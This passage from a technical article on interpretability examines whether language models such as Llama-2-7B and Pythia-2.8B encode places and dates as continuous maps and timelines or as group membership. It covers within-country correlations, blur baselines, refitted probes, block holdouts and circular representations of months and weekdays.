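| Correlation within continents | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.92 / 0.82 |
| Correlation within countries | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0 |
| Year of death, R² | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Correlation within centuries | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Correlation within decades | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |

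Llama-2's correlation for latitude within continents is 0.80, but this is weak evidence of regional detail. The oracle, which has no detail below the level of countries, gets 0.92, because most of the order within a continent depends on which country each place is in. Within countries, Llama-2's correlation falls to 0.35.

Barenholtz found that countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and that centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. Replacing Llama-2's predictions with group means raised R² to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude and year of death. The lower four rows of the next table, which complete the split, are calculated from these rounded figures and are not reported by Barenholtz.

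| Llama-2-7B | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| R² with group-mean predictions | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Between-group share of variance | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Between-group error | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Within-group error | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| True within-group variance | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Within-group R² | about −1.3 | about −2 | about −40 |

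For latitude, the total error is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Of this, 0.96 − 0.93 = 0.03 is between countries, which leaves 0.09 within them. The variance of the true latitudes within countries is only 0.04, so the within-country R² is 1 − 0.09/0.04, or about −1.3. Dividing by such a small number magnifies rounding error, so the published figures are consistent with values from −0.9 to −1.7 for latitude and from −1.4 to −2.8 for longitude, all well below zero.

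The calculation is valid only if the three figures for each target describe the same items. R² and the group-averaged R² both come from the 6,690 held-out places. Barenholtz gives the between-century share for the test set but doesn't specify which items the between-country shares describe. The oracle's scores of 0.96 and 0.97 on the held-out places are lower bounds for the between-country shares on those places, because no predictor that is constant within each country can score above η². A higher share would make the within-country R² more negative. The exact split also requires mean predictions calculated over the held-out places, which is the natural reading of Barenholtz's description.

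A negative within-country R² and a correlation of 0.35 together imply that the predictions spread too widely. Llama-2's predicted latitudes must vary within countries about 1.5 times as much as the true ones, and its predicted years of death must vary within a century about six times as much as the true ones.

### What counts as within-group error

The between-group part measures only shifts that a whole group shares, so the within-group part includes most of the error on places that the probe puts in the wrong country, as well as error on places it puts in the right one. Suppose that a country has 100 places in the test set, and the probe locates 99 of them correctly but puts the other 8,000 km from its true location, perhaps because a town in Texas shares its name with a city in France. The country's average prediction moves by 80 km, and the split assigns 1% of the squared error to the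 between-group part and 99% to the within-group part.

A few such confusions could account for a lot of Llama-2's within-country error of 0.09. Barenholtz's published figures don't show whether the error comes from many moderate misses or a few very large ones. A researcher can check by repeating the split without the places whose predictions land nearer to another country's mean than to their own country's, and reporting how many places this removes. Replacing the within-country correlation with a rank correlation, which depends only on order, also limits the influence of extreme misses.

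### How much local order a blurred map would show

A low within-group correlation doesn't by itself support the membership account, since a blurred continuous map would have one too. A simple model shows how low to expect it. Suppose that a probe recovers the true position plus random noise that is unrelated to countries, then shrinks the result to minimise squared error. The noise variance, as a share of the target's variance, must be $(1 - R^2)/R^2$ to produce the observed R², and the within-group correlation should be

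$$r_{\text{blur}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \eta^2}{(1 - \eta^2) + (1 - R^2)/R^2}} .$$

Barenholtz doesn't make this comparison, but the published figures allow it.

| | Observed correlation | Expected from blur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude within countries | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude within countries | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death within centuries | 0.12 | 0.12 |
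| Pythia-2.8B, latitude within countries | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude within countries | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death within centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For years of death, the observed and expected within-century correlations agree for both models. The median error is 95 years for Llama-2 and 133 years for Pythia, and even a continuous timeline with errors that large would order people within a century no better than these models do. The low correlations are therefore not evidence for or against one.

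For places, the observed correlations are lower than blur would produce, and rounding can't explain the whole difference. Position within a country is harder to recover than the overall error would suggest, which is some evidence that country membership plays a part. The activations could still contain local detail, because a probe fitted to world coordinates gains very little from ordering places within countries, where at most 4% of the variance lies. When Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama-2's activations and refitted the probe, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

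Llama-2's within-country correlations rise from only 0.10 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude before the first layer to 0.35 and 0.23 by layer 24, so the model's processing of a name adds some local order as well as helping to identify the country. Barenholtz also limited the probe to the 300 directions along which activations vary most. Llama-2's R² barely changed, at 0.86 and 0.87, but the within-country correlations fell to 0.29 and 0.18, so about a fifth of the measured local order depends on directions along which activations vary less.

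### The same question for newer models

Both models in this analysis date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published the same split for a newer one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) probed 17 open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Phi, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Ridge probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities in every model, with R² between about 0.43 and 0.68. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities brought R² close to zero. R² did not rise steadily with model size. It was 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.58 and 0.45 in Qwen2.5-72B.

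These scores are lower than Llama-2's, but the dataset had only 45 cities and each probe had about 36 for training, so the comparison can't show which model has the better map. The dataset also has too few cities per country to separate out the within-country error. The study shows that the global layout is present in many newer models, but not whether local order is.

Answers to direct questions suggest that newer models know something about position within countries. The 14 models in *GPSBench* matched coordinates to the right province 26% to 73% of the time, which a model that knew only countries would rarely manage. These results don't show whether a linear probe would find the same knowledge in the models' activations, but the released world list makes that easy to test on any open model.

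### Choosing the groups

The choice of groups determines what counts as local. Llama-2's within-group correlation for latitude is 0.80 when the groups are continents and 0.35 when they are countries. Smaller groups always leave less variance within groups, so η² rises and the within-group correlation usually falls, even if the predictions stay the same.

Countries are the natural choice for testing whether a model stores only country membership, but they vary greatly in size. A within-country comparison covers thousands of kilometres in Russia and a few in Monaco. A single pooled within-country correlation also gives the most weight to countries with many places and a wide range of latitudes, so a few large, well-covered countries could dominate the result on a list from English Wikipedia. Reporting both the pooled correlation and the median over individual countries would show whether this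 happens.

States and provinces are closer in size to one another, and they allow a second split inside a large country. The natural groups for New York are its boroughs, but group labels alone aren't a sufficient check there because some names reveal the location. Garg predicted coordinates from the spelling of names, using counts of two- to four-letter sequences without a language model. The R² was 0.61 for the world list, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. On New York, Llama-2-7B's probe scored only 0.22, while Llama-2-70B's scored 0.36, which is within the uncertainty of the spelling result. Garg attributes the New York spelling result to borough names and numbers in the strings. Numbered streets could also produce order within a borough, so the probe's within-borough correlation should be compared with the spelling predictor's.

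Equal-area cells keep the scale constant. In a grid of 500 km squares, for example, places within a cell are separated by similar distances in Siberia and western Europe. The cell borders have no political meaning, so they also provide a control for the membership account. If a model stores country membership, the oracle for countries will resemble the model's predictions more closely than an oracle for cells of similar size. However, a cell border can cut through a city.

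Cells and centuries are also both derived from the target itself. A person's century of death is the year of death with less precision, so an oracle that knows the century is bound to score well. If deaths were spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation would be $100/\sqrt{12}$, or about 29 years. The standard deviation over the whole list is roughly 450 years. The within-century share of the variance would then be (29/450)², or 0.4%, so the overall spread of death years is enough to reproduce the between-century share of 99.6%. Even three broad eras, divided at the years 500 and 1400, account for 80% of the variance, so an oracle that knows only the era would score slightly higher than Llama-2-7B, which reached 0.78.

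Grouping by decade leaves even less variation to measure. Dates within a decade have a spread of about 3 years, so a correlation of 0.02 is uninformative when the probe's median error is 95 years. Each group should be wide enough for a plausible map or timeline to show some order inside it, and we can check this with the blur formula before running the test.

Countries that straddle the 180° line, such as Fiji, need coordinates on a globe. Using degrees of longitude can put their group mean on the other side of the world and inflate the within-country variance.

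### Small groups and resampling

A country with only one place in the test set has no within-group variation, so its entire error counts as between-group error and it contributes nothing to the within-group correlation. When a country has only a few places, their random errors don't fully average out, so some of that scatter also counts as between-group error.

Small groups also inflate η². Randomly assigning $n$ items to $k$ groups gives an average between-group share of $(k - 1)/(n - 1)$, not zero. For the 273 countries and 6,690 places in Barenholtz's test set, this average is 0.04, and the within-group error counted as between-group error is only about 0.004 for latitude. Neither changes the conclusions. But for 45 cities in 30 countries, random groups would produce an average η² of 0.66. The oracle's R² doesn't have this bias because its means come from separate training data, so it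 is safer to use for small datasets.

Correlations for single countries are very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.80 with ten places, and about 0.17 to 0.51 with a hundred. Pooling the countries reduces this uncertainty, but places in the same country still aren't independent, because a probe that shifts Norway northwards shifts all the Norwegian places together. About a quarter of Llama-2's squared latitude error comes from these shared shifts. If all 273 countries had the same number of places, the average error over 6,690 places would be about as uncertain as an average over 1,000 independent ones.

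A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole groups. The researcher draws 273 countries at random, with replacement, from the 273 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All of a country's places are included each time it is drawn. The researcher recalculates every statistic on the resulting sample, repeats the whole process 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of each statistic's values. Barenholtz resampled whole countries and centuries this way and found that Llama-2's and Pythia's gains over static embeddings were larger than expected by chance.

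Resampling a test set while keeping the fitted probe fixed leaves out the uncertainty from the training names, because a new random training set would produce a somewhat different probe. For dates, the test set also contains only 29 centuries, and this kind of interval tends to be too narrow with so few groups.

### Measures that need no borders

All the measures so far except proximity error depend on a chosen list of groups, and proximity error averaged over all items mostly reflects the broad layout. Three other measures can show how agreement changes as distance increases.

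The simplest measure is neighbour overlap, the fraction of a place's $k$ nearest neighbours on the true map that are also among its $k$ nearest on the predicted map. Small values of $k$ test local agreement and large values test regional agreement. The overlap expected by chance is about $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of places, or 0.15% for 10 neighbours among 6,690 places. A probe that recovers only countries does far better than this, because picking 10 neighbours at random within a country of 100 places would get about 10% of them right. The group-mean oracle, with ties broken at random, is therefore a better baseline than chance. Neighbour overlap doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, and it would stay high if the map were cut into large pieces and rearranged.

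Pairwise distances add this missing information. The researcher measures the true and predicted distances between all pairs of places, sorts the pairs into bands by true distance (such as under 200 km, 200 to 1,000 km and over 1,000 km), and calculates a rank correlation within each band. Without the bands, distant pairs would dominate the correlation, because relatively few of the more than 22 million pairs formed by the 6,690 places are close together. Distances within a narrow band vary little, so even a good map will have lower correlations there than over the full range. For a fair comparison, the researcher can calculate the same correlations for the blurred map from earlier, which adds enough random noise to the true positions to match the probe's R².

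Researchers can also skip the probe and compare true distances with distances between activations, a method called representational similarity analysis. Wu and colleagues include this comparison for their 45 cities. Omitting the probe ensures that the geometry doesn't come from a probe's training labels, but activations also differ in many ways unrelated to location, which lowers the correlation. *More than Correlation* (2023), an earlier study of the language model DeBERTa-v2, trained probes on geographic distance as well as on latitude and longitude, and both kinds had low errors on held-out cities. The paper describes the overall map as satisfactory even though China and Japan were too close together, a kind of regional error that separate distance bands would reveal.

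The third measure finds the shift, rotation and scaling that best align the predicted map with the true one. With predicted positions $\hat{y}_i$ and true positions $y_i$ as vectors, it minimises

$$\sum_i \left\| y_i - (s Q \hat{y}_i + t) \right\|^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the scale, $Q$ the rotation and $t$ the shift. Statisticians call this Procrustes analysis. A researcher does it once for the whole world and then separately for the places within, say, 300 km of each of many centre points. If one map holds across scales, the local fits should need nearly the same rotation and scale as the global fit. If each region fits well only after its own rotation, there are good local maps but no common frame.

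A local fit on a flat map has four adjustable numbers, so it will look good for three or four places whatever the model has learned. Fitting on half the places in a region and measuring the error on the other half prevents this. The fitted scale is also worth reporting, because when predictions are mostly noise, the best fit shrinks them towards a single point, and the error looks moderate even though the map has no detail.

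The next table compares the measures on four invented faults.

| Fault | Neighbour overlap | Distance ranks | Best-fit alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every place at its country's mean | Low, but above chance | Weak in short bands, strong in long ones | Good globally, useless within countries |
| Whole map mirrored east to west | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect if the fit allows reflections |
| Each country turned upside down in place | High, except near borders | High, except for pairs across nearby borders | Fairly good globally; each country needs a half-turn |
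| Countries moved to one another's positions | High, except near borders | Poor in long bands | Poor globally, perfect within countries |

Pairwise distances can also test directly whether borders matter. Liétard and colleagues found that cities in the same country always had more similar representations than cities in different countries. But cities in the same country are also closer together on average, so a continuous map would produce this result too. A fairer test takes pairs of places that are all 100 to 200 km apart and compares the average predicted distance for pairs in the same country with the average for pairs separated by a border. On a continuous map, the two averages should be about equal. If the model stores mainly country membership, the average predicted distance will be much larger for pairs separated by a border.

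## Refitting the probe inside a region and with whole regions left out

A probe fitted to the whole world can order towns within countries badly either because the activations contain little information about where a town lies within its country or because the probe doesn't use that information. The probe can fit latitude well without it, since only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. Refitting the probe after removing the differences between countries shows which reason applies. Leaving whole regions out of training tests whether weights that work in some regions also work in others.

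### How a global probe can overlook local order

Suppose an activation holds only two numbers. The first mostly indicates the country but also varies between towns in ways unrelated to latitude. The second gives a town's position within its country exactly but varies much less. The table shows four invented towns in two countries, one centred on 30° N and the other on 30° S.

| Town | True latitude | First number | Second number | Global probe | Refitted probe |
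|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, northern country | 33 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 0.9 |
| B, northern country | 27 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 21.7 | −0.9 |
| C, southern country | −27 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −32.9 | 0.9 |
| D, southern country | −33 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −23.4 | −0.9 |

With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the global probe gives the first number a weight of 28.2 and the second a weight of 8.6. Its R² is 0.96, but it puts the two southern towns in the wrong order, and the within-country correlation is only 0.15. The second number can reduce the squared error by at most 36 out of 3,636. The full reduction requires a weight of 30, which adds 0.1 × 30² = 90 to the penalty. The first number's weight adds nearly as much to the penalty (79) but removes about 3,460 of the error.

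The first number also adds local errors. Its weight turns unrelated variation between towns into shifts of 5.6 degrees, which is more than the 3 degrees between each town and its country's mean. The fitted probe keeps this weight despite the errors because it also separates the two countries. Something similar could explain why Llama-2's predictions spread too widely within countries.

We now subtract each country's average from both numbers and refit the probe. After the subtraction, the first number rises with latitude in one country and falls in the other, so its weight drops to zero. The second number keeps its weight of 8.6, and the within-country correlation rises to 1. The R² for latitude falls to 0.005 because the predictions no longer depend on the country.

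### Removing country membership from real activations

Barenholtz ran this test on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Each place gets a code with one entry per country, set to 1 for the country it is in and 0 for the others. Barenholtz fitted a ridge regression that predicts activations from these codes, subtracted the predictions from the activations, and trained a new probe on the remainder. This is close to subtracting each country's average activation. For historical figures, the codes use centuries instead of countries.

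| Within-group correlation | Original probe | Refitted after removing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude within countries | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B, longitude within countries | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death within centuries | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude within countries | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, longitude within countries | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death within centuries | 0.10 | 0.09 |

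The subtraction removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places, and R² fell to 0.01 or less for both coordinates. Any map would produce a large fall, because even if the activations encoded latitude perfectly, what remained after the subtraction could account for only the 4% of latitude's variance that lies within countries. A within-country correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that 4%, or an R² of 0.012, which is in line with the observed values. The fall is therefore no evidence that the models store only country membership.

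The higher correlations show that the activations contain local order that the global probe didn't use. They also exceed the 0.48 and 0.42 expected from blur alone. The global probe therefore fell short of those values at least partly because it was fitted to minimize global error, which makes the shortfall weaker evidence for the membership account.

One set of weights produces these correlations in all countries, so the country maps are related, but they may not be parts of a single world map. Text often describes a town as being in the north of its country, and a model could store "northern part of the country" as a single feature for both Norway and Kenya. The refitted probe would then work well, but its predictions would measure position relative to each country's size. A researcher can test for this by checking whether moving 100 km north changes the prediction by the same amount in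 Sweden and Denmark. Another check is to apply the refitted weights to each country's average activation. If the model uses a single coordinate frame, the weights should also put Norway north of Kenya.

State and province names may contribute too, since a name like "Iowa's Dallas County" indicates which part of the country the county is in. The correlation pools all countries, so a few large ones with many places could account for much of the gain. Removing states and provinces as well as countries would show how much order remains within each state or province.

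For years of death, removing the differences between centuries from the activations took out less than 4% of their variance and almost all of the probe's R², but the refitted probe orders people within a century no better than before. The global probe therefore missed little order within centuries here, at least along a direction that all centuries share. Each century could still have its own direction.

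Anyone repeating the test should also subtract each group's mean from the target values before choosing the penalty. If the group means have been removed exactly from the activations, this doesn't change the weights for a given penalty, but it means cross-validation scores each penalty by local error alone. The obvious next step is to repeat the test on a newer model, which nobody appears to have done.

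### One probe per country

Fitting a separate probe to each country is simpler, and it finds local order that is encoded along different activation directions in different countries. The researcher keeps only the places in one country, fits a new probe to predict how many kilometres east and north of the country's centre each place lies, and scores the new probe and the global probe on the same held-out places. The researcher can then subtract each country's average activation and apply the new probe to another country.

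| Country's own probe | Same probe in other countries | Likely explanation for a global probe's poor local order |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | The activations contain little linear information about local position |
| Good | Good | The local directions are shared, but the global probe gave them too little weight |
| Good | Poor | Each country has its own local map |

Sample size is the main difficulty. A country with 200 places is a small training set for a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate, so a poor result may only mean the probe had too little data. Projecting the activations onto a few dozen of their main directions of variation helps, as long as there are far fewer directions than places. When Karkada and colleagues decoded years from word embeddings, the test error peaked where the number of directions equalled the number of training examples. A well-chosen ridge penalty also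 reduces this problem. For a fair comparison with the global probe, the researcher can refit that probe on an equally small random sample of places from around the world.

Gurnee and Tegmark's US list comes closest to a published test of this kind. A probe trained only on US places reaches an R² of 0.80 for Llama-2-7B, so the model's activations contain a good deal of spatial structure within one large country, although state membership could account for much of it. Because the US list takes its natural features and structures from the world list, a researcher could score the world probe and the US probe on the same places to show how much detail the world probe misses.

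### Probes on a few principal components

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that probes with thousands of weights could memorise much of their training data. They therefore trained probes on only the activations' largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This cut the number of weights by two to three orders of magnitude.

As Gurnee and Tegmark added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R², which depends on more than order. They see this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. In their view, position must account for enough variance to appear among the top dozen components, and the probe needs the extra weights to convert the model's coordinates into latitudes or dates. They also found that the first several components mainly separate types of entity, which explains why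 a probe needs more than a few components.

Part of the gap between the rank correlation and R² arises because, for well-scaled predictions, R² is roughly the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.7, for example, corresponds to an R² of about 0.49. The gap would appear even if the activations contained latitude itself plus noise. Squaring the rank correlation before comparing it with R² removes most of this effect.

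Karkada and colleagues offer another explanation. In their wave theory, the top components are the long, slow waves and later ones add resolution. They found slow variation of this kind across the 48 contiguous US states in word embeddings, text embeddings and a language model's activations. With $r$ components and a space of $D$ dimensions, the theory gives a squared decoding error that shrinks as

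$$\varepsilon^2 \sim r^{-1/D} .$$

Halving the squared error takes twice as many wave components on a timeline and four times as many on a map. The first few components would put most places in roughly the right order, and later ones would add detail rather than convert units.

If later components only convert coordinates, order within countries should be nearly complete by the time global order is, whereas if they add resolution, local order should keep improving. The limited evidence favours added resolution, since Llama-2-7B's within-country correlations fell much more than its R² when Barenholtz kept only 300 components. Plotting the within-country correlation against the number of components would be a better test.

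### Leaving out countries, boroughs and centuries

In a block holdout, a researcher leaves a whole group out of the probe's training data and tests the probe on that group. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for each country, state, borough, century, decade or year in turn, depending on the list. The table gives Llama-2-70B's average proximity errors, where 0.5 is chance. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the probe's advantage over chance that remains when the block is left out.

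| List | Block | Error with block in training | Error with block left out | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 99% |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 96% |
| *New York Times* headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 94% |

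Leaving out a century barely affects the probes' accuracy on dates, but it is a mild test. The missing century has neighbours on both sides, except at the ends of the list, and is only about as wide as the errors these probes already make (a median of 95 years for Llama-2-7B). Leaving out one of New York's five boroughs removes a large part of the city, and the result is not far from chance. Model size made little difference to the world result, with an error for held-out countries of 0.170 for the 7B model, 0.156 for the 13B and 0.164 for the 70B.

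Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probes placed the held-out countries and states. The predicted centre of a held-out group was usually in the right direction from the middle of the map but in the wrong place. They consider this weak evidence that the probes extract features the model has explicitly learned, while memorising the transformation from the model's coordinates to human ones.

Labels alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a probe in the earlier nine-city example is trained only on Italy, with a mean latitude of 42, and Kenya, with a mean of −1. If the activations contain only separate country features, "is in Norway" is never active during training and gets no weight. The probe then predicts a latitude of 20.5 for all three Norwegian cities, the average of the other two countries. If Italy and Norway also share a feature, "is in Europe", a ridge probe with a very small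 penalty attributes Italy's position partly to "is in Italy" and partly to "is in Europe", which raises its prediction for Norway to 27.7. This is correctly north of the average but still 36 degrees too far south.

The results are therefore evidence against entirely separate country labels, but not against a hierarchy of shared ones, which Gurnee and Tegmark say they can't rule out. Their idea of a memorised transformation also works only if the model's coordinates are more complicated than a flat map. A linear conversion between two flat coordinate systems has only six parameters, which the remaining countries would easily determine. The probe should then place a missing country correctly, apart from noise and some shrinkage from the penalty. A curved sheet like the one Karkada and colleagues describe could explain the errors, because a straight line fitted to part of a curve can fail on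 the rest of it.

### Leaving out continents and long periods

Barenholtz left out much larger blocks: each of five continents in turn, and each of five periods with roughly equal numbers of deaths. Barenholtz chose layer 19 in advance so that the held-out data couldn't influence the choice. The table gives Llama-2-7B's median errors.

| Continent left out | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|
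| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° |
| None (random split) | 3° | 8° |

Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude over all held-out continents combined. Every other representation Barenholtz tested, including Pythia and several sets of static embeddings, also scored below zero on both coordinates. When periods were left out, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with 0.78 and 0.68 under a random split.

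A negative R² doesn't mean that nothing carried over, because the score compares the probe with the overall mean, and the held-out group helps to determine that mean. Suppose a group contains a share $p$ of the items and its own mean is a distance $d$ from the overall mean. A constant guess based on the other groups then misses the group's mean by $d/(1-p)$. With five equal groups and a between-group share of η², guessing this way for every group gives

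$$R^2 = -\tfrac{9}{16}\,\eta^2 .$$

If the five periods account for 80% of the variance in year of death, the constant guess scores −0.45, well below Llama-2's 0.19. This formula doesn't apply exactly to the continents, because they are unequal in size, but a constant guess would score below zero there too. Reporting the constant guess's score next to the probe's would make the results much easier to interpret.

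The longitude result for the Americas is still a near-total failure. An error of 152.5° moves a typical place at 85° W to about 67° E, in the middle of Eurasia, roughly where a guess based on the other continents would fall.

### Whether continents ask too much of a linear probe

One objection to the continent test is that it requires the probe to extrapolate. The Americas and Oceania lie at opposite ends of the longitude range, and a probe trained on the other continents was never fitted to longitudes like theirs.

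Ecologists have a similar dispute over how to test maps of forests or species. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) describe random splits and distant blocks as the two ends of an "extrapolation continuum". Random splits overstate a model's accuracy when the training points are clustered, and distant blocks overstate its error when the training points cover the area well. They cite a global map of nematode abundance with an R² of 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under spatial cross-validation. They recommend choosing test points so that their distances to the training data match the distances expected when the model is used.

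A probe tests an explanation rather than predicting locations, which are already known, and Linnenbrink and colleagues acknowledge that models built for explanation may need a different evaluation. If latitude and longitude were two straight directions in the activations, the same weights would hold everywhere and extrapolation would be easy, so success on a left-out continent would have been strong evidence for a single linear map. Failure is much less informative, because features for region membership, a curved map and a probe that relied on regional shortcuts would all produce it.

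Extrapolation explains only part of the error on left-out continents. Africa and Europe lie between other continents in longitude, and their longitude errors are 17° and 24°, compared with about 150° for the Americas and Oceania, which are at the ends. In latitude, Europe and Oceania are at the northern and southern ends and have the largest errors. But Asia lies between Europe and Oceania in longitude, and its longitude error is still 70°. The Americas cover much the same latitudes as the other continents together, yet their latitude error is 27°, about nine times the error under a random split. In these cases the probe failed even though it had trained on places across nearly the whole range of values. The activations for a left-out continent may differ from those in the training data, since the continent has its own languages and institutions.

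For dates, the contrast between interior and edge blocks is clearer.

| Period left out | Llama-2-7B, median error |
|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 years |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 years |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 years |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 years |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 years |
| None (random split) | 101 years |

The three interior periods have errors close to the random split's overall figure, so the probe can predict dates across a gap of two centuries. It could do this without ordering the deaths inside the gap. If deaths were spread evenly from 1600 to 1814, guessing the midpoint for everyone would give a median error of about 54 years, lower than the probe's 97. The period from 1386 to 1599 is also probably close to the average date of the other periods, so a constant guess would do fairly well there. The result for 1600 to 1814 is more informative, because if the model had only an unrelated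 label for each century, the probe would date those people several hundred years too early.

### Holdouts on newer models

All these holdouts use Llama-2 or Pythia, and the closest tests on newer models have different targets. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen3 models to recognise whether a question was about direction, distance, topology or a combination of these. Accuracy was almost 100% on a random split but about 76% on questions about a region of the UK that was missing from the training data. Because the classifiers didn't predict locations, this result shows that a drop in accuracy on a new region isn't always evidence about a model's map of locations, and unfamiliar names may be enough to cause one.

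Chu and colleagues tested models on withheld parts of Los Angeles and London by scoring their descriptions of locations rather than predicted coordinates. Before any training on the two cities, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B wrote descriptions that matched the real ones less well than descriptions picked at random from the training data. This suggests weak local knowledge, but the score also depends on how well the models interpret written coordinates.

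### A graded series from city to continent

A series of holdouts of increasing size would be more informative than any single holdout. At the middle scales, each political block needs a control block with about as many places, drawn without regard to borders.

| Scale | Left out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| City | All places within 25 km of a city centre | The same number of places chosen at random |
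| Province | One province | A circle that crosses provincial borders |
| Country | One country | A circle that covers parts of several countries |
| Region | Several neighbouring countries | A circle that covers parts of more countries |
| Continent | One continent | A constant guess based on the other continents |

Holding out circles that cross borders distinguishes a model that mainly stores country membership from one that stores a continuous map. If the model mainly stores country membership, leaving out a circle that covers half of France and half of Germany should reduce the probe's accuracy only slightly, because the probe can still learn both countries' positions from the other halves. Leaving out all of France should reduce it much more. If the model stores a continuous map, the two holdouts should reduce accuracy by about the same amount, because borders make no difference. The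 held-out blocks should also include pairs of interior and edge regions of similar size, such as Austria and Portugal, to separate the effect of size from that of extrapolation.

Places near the edge of a block are still close to the training data. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) describes the usual remedy, an exclusion buffer, which leaves places within a set distance of the block out of both the training and test sets. A wide buffer around a small block can remove most of the surrounding region, so it is worth trying several widths and plotting the error against the distance to the nearest training place.

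Repeating the fit hundreds of times takes little compute. The ridge formula uses only the matrices $A^{\top}A$ and $A^{\top}Y$, and the researcher can subtract a block's contribution from each without recomputing the rest.

For each block, the results should include how far and in what direction its predicted centre lies from the middle of the map, and the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting the block's means. R² within a single block is less useful because, as Barenholtz notes, the true positions vary so little there. Gurnee and Tegmark's averages and Barenholtz's median errors don't show whether places inside a left-out block are predicted in the right order. If a probe trained without Norway still puts Tromsø north of Trondheim and Trondheim north of Stavanger, weights learned in other countries recover Norway's internal layout, even if the whole country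 is placed too far south.

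## Checking dates from days to centuries

Years lie along a line, while hours, weekdays and months repeat in cycles that latitude doesn't have. For example, 31 December 1999 came only once, but it was also a Friday and the last day of a month, both of which recur. A representation of dates that agrees across scales has to combine the line with several cycles, so that the end of December 1999 leads into January 2000 and not back to January 1999.

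The timelines described so far test only for a linear representation of time, and only at a coarse scale. Llama-2-7B's probe for year of death barely orders people who died in the same century, so it provides no information about months or days. Researchers study months and days with other inputs, mostly their written names, and often in somewhat newer models.

### Circles of weekdays and months

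In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B without choosing a concept in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In both models, the weekdays lay in order around a circle in one group's plot, and the months did in another's. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

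Karkada and colleagues derive a circle for months and an open curve for years from word statistics. A circle suits months because January follows December, whereas years don't repeat. If the ends of the curve for a century come close together, the straight-line distance between the activations for 1900 and 1999 understates the time between those years.

To read a month from a circle, Engels and colleagues trained a probe with two outputs on the five directions along which the activations vary most. For month $m$, numbered from 0 to 11, the target is

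$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right).$$

A linear probe for the month number would do badly here because it has to give December and January values 11 apart, although they are neighbours on the circle. Even if the circle is perfect and there is no noise, the probe can reach an R² of only 0.63 from the circle alone. A low score for months can therefore mean that the model stores them as a cycle.

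A model can represent the days of the week in a circle and still be unable to do arithmetic with them. GPT-2 solved 8 of 49 problems such as "two days from Monday", about as many as guessing would, while Llama 3 8B solved 29, and 143 of 144 similar problems with months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition and converts the sum back to a circular form in its late layers.

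Equal intervals should also take up equal parts of the circle, about 30° per month. The circular probe can't test this, because its training targets are already evenly spaced. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learned a two-dimensional map from the activations and found June, July and August closer together than the winter months. This observation comes from a plot, and a learned map can distort distances, so measuring the distances between the months' average activations would be a more direct check.

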